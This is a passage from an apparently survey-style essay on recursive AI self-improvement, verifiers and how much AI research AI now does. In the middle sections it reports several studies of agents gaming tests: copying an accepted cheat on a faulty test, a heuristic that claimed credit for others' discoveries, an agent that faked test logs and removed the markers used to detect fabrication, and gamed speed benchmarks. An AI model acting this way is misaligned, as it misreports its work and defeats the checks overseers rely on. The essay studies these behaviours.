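2. Coverage: the agent keeps generating varied enough experience to find the behaviour that the observer wants.
3. Scale: the agent has enough computing power and memory.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because an agent can use feedback to correct its behaviour but can't use it to correct the feedback. R-Zero stopped meeting this condition when its voted answers got worse. RemoteZero plateaued on fixed data because it lacked coverage. Schaul treats scale as a temporary problem because computing power keeps growing, but Ord's estimates of how steeply the cost of reinforcement learning rises give reason to doubt that the problem is temporary.

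Schaul's main example was a system that would prove the Riemann hypothesis. It would contain an agent, a proof checker such as Lean, a list of theorems to prove and a growing collection of lemmas. The agent would earn a point for each new proof the checker accepted. Two years later Claude produced a Lean proof of the hypothesis, but Alpöge had steered it towards the right approach. So Schaul was right that a strong checker could support a proof that hard, but the proof doesn't show that a closed system could have found it.

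For work without a proof checker, Schaul proposes many narrow "language games", such as debate or negotiation, each with its own rules and scoring. A separate critic would choose which games are worth playing, partly based on their results. This is a sensible way to cover more kinds of work, and the critic could be less precise than one that scores every answer. But the critic would still need a standard for what counts as a good result. Schaul also expects that people building a superhuman AI would want to keep checking it from outside, so the system would no longer be closed.

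### When the right terms don't exist yet

Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that even a perfect check would not be enough for original science. Search looks for answers within a given set of terms, but some of the greatest advances came from new terms, such as "entropy" or "gene". They call the difficulty of inventing such terms the vocabulary gap. Their test case is whether a model that has never seen any mathematics would come up with the concept of number after being shown five apples, seven chairs and three people, and then reuse it elsewhere. They say no current system does this.

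By their definition, a useful new term must shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition, and it must let the search solve some problems it could not solve before. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, with 100 options for each, so a blind search has 10²⁰ possibilities. If the solution repeats the same pair of steps five times, a single term for that pair shortens it to five steps and cuts the possibilities to about 10 billion.

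But a program could find this term by searching. There are only 10,000 possible pairs of steps, and it could look for pairs that recur in problems it has already solved. Cao and Yang acknowledge that a system called DreamCoder does something similar, turning recurring pieces of its programs into new functions that it uses to solve later tasks. They reply that it works only in a narrow area with a fixed set of tasks and a ready-made check. So their argument shows only that machines have invented terms in limited settings, not that search can never invent them.

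The stronger part of their argument is about what they call the verifier gap, the difficulty of telling which new terms are worth keeping. Sometimes the test is clear but slow, as when a drug takes years to go through clinical trials. In other cases no existing test can measure the value of a new concept, because the problems it will help with can't be stated without it. A loop that keeps only what raises its current score would throw such a concept away.

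People have the same problem, though, and science has still advanced. Cao and Yang suggest this is because many researchers follow their curiosity in different directions, and some keep working on ideas that look useless until someone finds a use for them. They propose that groups of AI agents could do the same. That would take much more compute than keeping only the best candidate, and agents that learned from each other's accepted work could lose the variety that makes the approach useful.

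### How cheating spreads

In the earlier example, the verifier made each mistake independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how one mistake can lead to many more when agents can see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong. For example, the faulty test might require 13 when the right answer was 12. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed a test or reported the fault, while a cheating agent made its code return 13.

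Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. After they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent did. Some of the other results suggest why:

- Telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, even though they had seen no cheating.
- Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.
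- An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.
- After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39 percent.

Other agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and they can learn from it how to pass a test that honest code always fails. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method.

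Vaid also put one cheating agent in each of several 256-agent networks, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30 percent of agents were cheating, or 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. In a separate experiment, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat was marked as accepted by the system, compared with 20 percent when it had no label.

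This is strong evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but weaker evidence about how often it will. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

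The agents' underlying models did not change during these experiments. In a search-and-train loop, however, accepted work can become training data, and Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would then have lasting effects.

### Can the checks keep up?

One approach is to train the verifier alongside the model. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver and trains it on pairs of answers that can be ranked without the judge. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, because only the Solver was trained to answer well. In the other, the Solver's single attempt ranks below an answer assembled from its solutions to smaller parts of the task.

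The 4-billion-parameter model improved through all ten rounds on both checkable and open-ended tasks, whereas R-Zero and another rival peaked after two. With a frozen judge, it improved at a similar rate for three rounds and then levelled off. On open-ended tasks, its average score rose from 9.6 to 20.8, or to 16.4 with the frozen judge.

The rankings were often wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an independent judge, preferred the assembled answer only 21 percent of the time in the first round. This later rose to 70–80 percent. J-Zero is the best evidence here that a judge can improve along with the model it trains. But Chu and colleagues tested only small models, their judge had learned from preference data before the loop began, and language models also score the open-ended benchmarks.

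Automatic translation into formal proof is the most successful solution in mathematics. AlphaProof's translator made many mistakes in 2024, but the Riemann proof shows how far formal checking had come by November 2026. Experts no longer have to follow every line to know that the proof is valid, but they do have to confirm that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly, which DeepMind's grader failed to do. This approach doesn't yet help with questions such as whether an experiment tested the right thing, because nobody knows how to state them formally.

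Hidden tests would catch the cheat in Vaid's experiments, since code that returns 13 for one known input gains nothing on unseen inputs. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes such tests, but did not try this. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, an overview by the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), reports that one self-modifying system already keeps secret the score used to decide which of its versions survive. Hidden tests become less reliable with reuse, though, because a company that repeatedly picks the version with the best score will gradually select for quirks that suit those tests.

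Much of AI research has measurable targets, such as how fast a model trains or how well it scores. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. It proposed changes to the training, tried them and decided which to keep. It finished eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

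Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while its external results were not improving, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. This shows that an AI system can detect when a measure has stopped working. But it could do so only because it also had a measure from outside the loop that people had chosen.

Chen, Wang and Qu think judging proposed research directions could become a checkable task, because people can compare a model's verdicts with those of expert reviewers. When researchers tested twelve frontier models on 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading AI conference, all of them were too optimistic to serve even as a first filter. Deciding which questions to ask is even harder to test, and a system with an excellent verifier could keep improving its answers to a question that no longer matters.

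## Has any program become better at improving itself?

Programs have rewritten parts of themselves since about 1980, and several did better at their tasks afterwards. The argument for self-improvement also requires the new version to be better at making the next change. Few researchers have tested this directly. In one careful attempt in 2026, a rewritten research agent and the agent that had rewritten it performed equally well.

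### EURISKO's dishonest rule

In the 1970s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM that explored elementary mathematics. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a looser version of any concept that has very few examples. AM arrived at ideas like prime numbers and then stopped producing much of interest. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which stayed the same while AM moved on to new concepts. His next program, EURISKO, could examine, change and test its own heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when that heuristic helped to produce something valuable.

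EURISKO's best-known success was designing fleets for the war game Traveller. Lenat won the American championship with its designs in 1981 and 1982, and he gave the program about 40 percent of the credit and himself 60. Ren and colleagues, following a 1987 criticism by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, think EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand.

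The program's own scoring could not have done that job. One new heuristic earned an almost perfect score without any visible benefit. Lenat eventually found that it searched for valuable discoveries made by other heuristics and added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was reward hacking, decades before the term was common. Lenat then put the scoring code where the heuristics could not change it, and designers of self-modifying systems still do much the same.

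Nobody measured whether EURISKO's later heuristics were better than its early ones at producing new heuristics. Lenat and John Seely Brown later suggested that AM had worked largely because it was written in Lisp. A small random change to a short Lisp definition often gives another meaningful mathematical idea, whereas most programs break when changed at random. Systems built on language models have an advantage because the changes the model proposes usually make sense.

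### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It needs no human judge because it rewrites its own code only after a proof. One part of the program does its ordinary work while another searches for proofs, using a formal description of the machine's code, hardware and rewards and the available information about its surroundings. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, once it has proved that switching to the new code now would earn more expected reward than continuing to run the old code.

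Suppose such a machine has 1,000 seconds left and earns one point for each 10-second task. It finds a rewrite of its code that halves the time per task and takes one second to install. Switching would earn 199 points instead of 100. But if the machine kept its old code, it could continue searching and might soon find an even better rewrite. It must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber could therefore argue that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available to it, given what it can prove.

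Researchers have built small partial versions of the Gödel machine but never a full one. Searching for proofs about a program of realistic size takes far too long. Worse, the benefits of a useful change can seldom be proved at all. Whether a new prompt helps a language model fix more bugs depends on billions of weights and on which bugs people report, and nobody knows how to write axioms from which the answer would follow. The only practical way to find out is to try the prompt on some bugs, which gives evidence but no proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some good rewrites have no proof even in principle, but the machine would run out of time long before that mattered.

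### Testing instead of proof

In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It starts with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by how well it improved a set of other programs.

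That score measures skill at improving, which most later experiments do not measure directly. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on the design of agents, reports that the average score rose from round to round when the language model was GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. GPT-4 came up with strategies that computer scientists already knew, such as genetic algorithms. Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stayed the same. A better improver makes better use of GPT-4's suggestions without improving their quality.

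The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI published in 2025, applies the same idea to a whole coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, meaning the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The model is fixed, and the agent rewrites the harness. The procedure works like this:

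1. It starts an archive containing one simple agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
3. A model reads the record of the parent's failures and writes a diagnosis.
4. The parent edits its own code accordingly, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

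*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) classifies this as joint updating, since the diagnosis and the agent both shape each change. Keeping the weaker children helps because a change that lowers the score can lead to a later one that raises it.

The machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects, from 20 to 50 percent. *Beyond Superintelligence* also cites this result as a sign that people are now building the loop. On a second benchmark, with problems in several programming languages, the score rose from about 14 to 31 percent. The successful changes included finer tools for viewing and editing files, and having the agent write several fixes and choose among them. The improved agent also beat the original when run with a different language model and on programming languages not used in the search, so its gains were not specific to one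 model.

It also cheated. One agent produced a fake log of passing tests that it had never run. When the researchers rewarded versions for avoiding such fabrications, one version removed the markers that the checking code used to detect them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that coding skill and skill at self-modification are the same thing. This is reasonable for a coding agent, because rewriting its harness is a coding task. It would fail for an agent that translates poetry, since getting better at translation wouldn't help it edit its code. A later system, Hyperagents, addresses this by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program that the system can edit in full.

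Even in coding the assumption is imperfect, because a version with a high score may have worse descendants than a middling one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that the Huxley Gödel Machine therefore estimates a version's value from the success of all its descendants, which comes closer to selecting for the ability to improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) adds that an agent can't improve beyond what its test can measure. In the university's Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluator evolves alongside the agent. Zhang and colleagues note that this happens in stages, so that the target isn't constantly moving.

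Much of the gain may also come from using more compute. *Dalek* cites a 2026 comparison between automatic harness improvement and a simpler approach that let the model use more compute on each problem. Both had the same feedback and the same amount of model use. Rewriting the harness did not consistently do better, and its gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

### AlphaEvolve's one percent

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, and the best versions so far go into the next prompt as examples. A person supplies the starting program and the code that scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that step 23 percent faster and cut total training time by about 1 percent.

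Here the system did help improve itself, since Gemini proposed the edits and the next Gemini benefits from them. But the saving was only 1 percent, and it would take about 110 such savings every year to match the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. The saving also doesn't make the next one any easier to find, except by freeing a little compute. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that AI can contribute to its own development, but very weak evidence that each contribution makes further ones easier.

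### Eight days with AIDE²

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the most thorough experiment of this kind so far. They work at Weco AI, which sells research agents. Their system, AIDE², has two agents. The inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to a target or improving another agent's harness, with a fixed budget for each. The outer agent reads the inner agent's code and results and proposes a rewrite of the code. The system keeps the rewrite only if it raises the average score on data the inner agent never sees.

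In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

Those grades determined which rewrites were kept, so some of the rise could be due to luck or overfitting to the chosen tasks. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the run, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. The weather result is the most striking because the run had included nothing like it. Two of the improved versions found the same kind of change to the forecasting model's numerical methods on every attempt. The original agent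 and Weco's production agent each found a comparable change in at most one of three attempts.

Many of the changes are ones a good engineer might make. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies instead of always building on its best solution so far, as the original did. It also puts a short summary of its history in each prompt instead of the whole history, which made typical prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter. Some of the additions are useless. For example, a rule meant to guard against lucky scores never changed a choice.

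The run also reduced cheating, although nobody had selected for that. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write fast code for graphics processors, then put the code into real training programs to check whether it was still faster. The original agent had gamed the speed test in 55 percent of cases, the production agent in 39 percent, and the final agent in 32 percent. The final agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case if any one failed.

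None of this shows a program getting better at improving itself, because the outer agent, Weco's production agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, did not change during the eight days. The inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The system kept proposals 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The gaps between them do not shrink, as one would expect from an improver that stays the same.

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They used the self-improved agent from step 47 as the outer agent and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each started from the same inner agent and ran for 50 steps, three times. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The self-improved agent got near its final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but they call the result inconclusive because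 each side had only three runs. More runs, and a test of every final agent on the outside benchmarks, would have cost too much.

This is a good test. The self-improved agent began as a stripped-down program and did as well in the outer role as the production agent that had rewritten it. But for the loop to work, the new agent must do better than its maker, and the final grades show no sign of that.

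### Agents that train models

Changing a harness takes little computing compared with training a model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that made a 30-billion-parameter model better at logic puzzles and nearly matched the best human entry in a public competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same training code, which people had written and checked. One agent left the code unchanged to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes. Another agent then summarised the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the instructions for the next round.

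| Round | Best internal score | Competition score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the internal score was no longer very informative, so the system changed its instructions. This was a real change in how it searched, based on its own evidence. But the meta agent worked under fixed rules that it could not edit, including one that required it to treat the competition score as authoritative. Shi and colleagues call the 0.86 a held-out score, but the system read the competition leaderboard after every round and used it to decide what to try next. With so few rounds, this probably inflated the result only slightly.

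In an earlier design, Shi and colleagues gave the agents separate jobs, as in a human research team, and each agent built on the others' unfinished work. That design failed because random variation accumulated along with the real improvements until nobody could tell which changes had helped. In the version that worked, each round started from the original code and carried over only the instructions and a list of dead ends. A system of this kind may therefore have to give up some accumulated work for anyone to tell whether it is improving.

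The agents improved a model that was not used to improve anything else. Shi and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that agents can run this kind of training at a realistic scale, but they acknowledge that the evidence comes from one campaign, one model and one benchmark. They have since used the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

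*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent better training methods. The researchers consider this the most important skill, because a better algorithm improves every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. They gave agents ten research projects, each with its own working training method. An agent had four hours on one graphics processor to improve the method. Its code then ran from scratch for up to twelve hours, and a scoring program hidden from the agent compared the result with that of the original method.

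A useless model scores 0, the original method scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. The 290 attempts by six systems averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent ended up with something worse than it had been given, or with nothing.

These scores are less bleak than they look, because a score of 1 is often impossible. On one task, a score of 1 would require a small model to solve every problem in a hard programming benchmark. On another, an agent raised image-recognition accuracy from 68.6 to 70.1 percent just by combining existing models in a better way, but scored only 0.143. Chi and colleagues did not have human researchers try the tasks, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

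Of the 263 agent submissions whose changes could be classified, 141 only adjusted settings like the length of training or the learning rate. The other 122 changed the learning method itself and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems changed the method more often, so their strength explains part of that gap. Raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed the method from 8 to 64 percent and roughly doubled the average score.

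The best submissions began by building a measurement tool. One agent, asked to combine 72 image models, first wrote a tool that tested a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. On a puzzle-solving task, several agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of optimal solutions they generated themselves, and went from 17 percent to a perfect score. Most submissions, however, tuned someone else's method. Chi and colleagues published these results in August 2026. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, so the averages are probably out of date.

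### What would count as real recursion?

Suppose an early version of an agent raises a program's score from 20 to 30, and a later version raises it from 45 to 50. These gains don't show which version is the better improver, because gains get harder as scores rise. To find out, researchers can give both versions the same starting program and budget and compare what they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*.

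A review of 114 studies of self-improving systems found that 26 claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran earlier and later improvers from the same starting point on the same budget. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine used a weaker control, comparing a full run with one in which the agent that made the changes stayed frozen. The full run did better, which shows that letting the improver change helps over a whole run. But the two runs soon have different programs to work on as well as different improvers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the improver's ability.

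| System | What it could change | What judged the change | Was the new version better at the next change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EURISKO | Its heuristics | Its own scores, and Lenat | Nobody measured |
| Gödel machine | All of its code | Proof | Nobody has fully built one |
| STOP | The improver program | Success at improving other programs | Yes with GPT-4, no with weaker models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness | Coding benchmarks | Probably, judging by the run with a frozen improver |
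| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people gave it | Scoring code | Not tested |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's harness | Hidden scores on research tasks | Tie in three runs each |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training methods and its search instructions | Internal and competition scores | Not tested |

Of the 90 studies in the audit that describe their own system as recursively self-improving, only 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results. Only 60 percent tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose it. The audit mentions a robotics study in which repeated changes passed the study's tests, but the robot never completed the task. Even the four proper swap tests can only show that one improver beats another. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage grows.

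A toy example shows that a program can become better at improving itself. Sunehag describes a program that builds an index to a list of words. Each round makes two more words quick to find and takes less work than the round before. If the first division of the list made in one round is undone, the next round takes as much work as that one did, so the saving comes from the earlier improvement. This result holds only for a short sequence of requests chosen to produce it.

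Other researchers rank systems by how much they do for themselves. In September 2026, Duan and colleagues proposed five levels on the way to "the last AI built by humans". Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the lowest level as mostly led by people. At higher levels, a system finds its own weaknesses and decides what to do about them, and at the top it improves its own method of improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on agents that control robots, places its system on the first three levels and doesn't claim the fifth. The scale shows who does the work but not how good the work is, so *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats autonomy and strength of evidence separately.

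Zhang and colleagues propose a threshold instead. In the late 1940s the computing pioneer John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He concluded that machines below some critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. He also concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs a working body and a description of that body that it can copy. Zhang and colleagues argue by analogy that an AI can sustain its own improvement only if it can form a sufficiently complete description of itself, run that description to see what it would do, and use the result to choose its changes. They call this ability introspection and prove that programs with it can exist. They think current language models have only a partial form of it, because a model has incomplete access to its own workings and limited depth of computation.

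The proof shows what is possible for programs in general. The claim that language models fall short is the researchers' own assessment, as they acknowledge, and so is the claim that the models need introspection at all. There are good reasons to doubt that they need it. Evolution produced people without any organism understanding its own genome. AI researchers have improved neural networks for decades while understanding very little of what goes on inside them, and an agent could do the same by training a successor and testing it. An agent can also read all of its harness, which is ordinary code. Introspection would probably help an agent choose better changes and waste fewer tests, but the evidence that self-improvement requires it is weak.

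### What the surveys conclude

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He said that systems that refine themselves through feedback are decades old, and that the hard part is doing the research that leads to a more powerful successor. He added that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also improve its training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

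Bentley is right that the experiments are a long way from that. The agents in AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose predecessors go back to EURISKO, rewrote software around a model that somebody else had trained. His conditions are too strict, though. A system that could improve only its own training methods, while people kept building its hardware, might still make each generation better at producing the next. A-Evolve-Training has already done a little to improve its own training methods. Duan and colleagues raise the more practical worry that self-improvement becomes pointless if developing and testing each new version costs more than the improvement is worth.

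*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement. In another survey, Zhang and colleagues are a little more sceptical, finding that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. Chen, Wang and Qu found that nearly all the papers in their survey measure improvement against a fixed test from outside the system. They also note that outsiders know only what the leading AI companies choose to publish, so the most advanced attempts may be missing from the literature.

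## How much of AI research do AI systems now do?

AI systems now do most of the coding and much of the routine experimental work at the leading AI companies, while people still choose most of the research directions. Nearly all the evidence comes from these companies. They mostly measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, rather than progress, which is harder to count.

### Code and agent hours

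In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is probably accurate, but it doesn't measure who decided what the code should do.

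The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That rate had been flat for four years, so something clearly changed, but Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Models may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and some of the new work would not have been worth a person's time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they did not save four years of labour, because Anthropic would probably not have paid someone to spend that long on them.

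Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Slightly earlier evidence from outside Anthropic is less favorable. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests.

OpenAI measures time instead of code. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described the August figure as three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured running time, so an hour an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent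 finding a bug. Use also varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used over $600 of model time a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

OpenAI also announced that it had met a goal it set in autumn 2025, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. Its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns also need supervision, so the label is reasonable. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

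Some of OpenAI's other data suggest that agents have removed obstacles. Researchers post fewer requests for technical help on an internal channel, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. Experiments per person reached a record in August, though the company's compute supply had also grown a great deal.

The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, reports a more direct measure from Anthropic. Claude led fewer than 1 percent of the AI research tasks Anthropic tracked in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It at least collaborated with a researcher on more than 90 percent. That is a very fast change, although the share of tasks doesn't show how much each one mattered.

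### Does more code mean more research?

A July 2026 note from METR tried to work out what eight times the code implies for a researcher's total output. In one standard economic model, output is

code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, and AI speeds up coding but nothing else, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. METR found that all the models it tried put the gain above two. But the calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. If the new code were twice as wordy, the real increase would be fourfold and the gain would be 2.

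Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. The essay says that a company with so large a gain should be moving far faster, and that such a gain would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

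In February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20 percent. The poll covered a newer model, and the two figures also measure different things, since people can write code four times faster and still wait as long for a training run to finish.

Self-reports have been wrong before. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR reported in February 2026 that it had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The new trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that stood to gain most, so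 its results would understate how much AI speeds up developers.

METR has tried other methods since:

- A METR researcher had a language model read 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The time saved ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because people give agents the tasks that suit them.
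- A METR survey published in May 2026 asked people how much more valuable AI made their work. They said 1.3 times for March 2025 and twice for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Anthropic used a staff survey to support its February 2026 risk report, but METR's review found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. By October, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model were reporting on Slack that they were about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence too, because people had answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

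### The pace of a whole company

The best independent evidence comes from a METR study that avoided asking people how productive they felt. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single index, its version of one that Epoch AI maintains. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

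According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The drop to 1.4 matters because some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may come from catching up. Mowshowitz, who generally expects fast progress, points out that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. METR also warned that the gain may be limited to well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

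Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

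METR's 80 percent has also drawn a specific objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute here means the compute a company uses to test ideas, excluding the final training run. If AI doubles the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up 1.46 times. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, and AI labour explains slightly less than half of the extra speed. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. This is an inference from incentives, not from Anthropic's accounts, and if AI was the reason for buying the compute, AI could reasonably get credit for part of that effect too. But the objection matters for future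 progress, because chips cost money and copies of a model's labour mostly don't.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Even so, METR heard that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. So a company can move perhaps twice as fast while its AI systems remain assistants.

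### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

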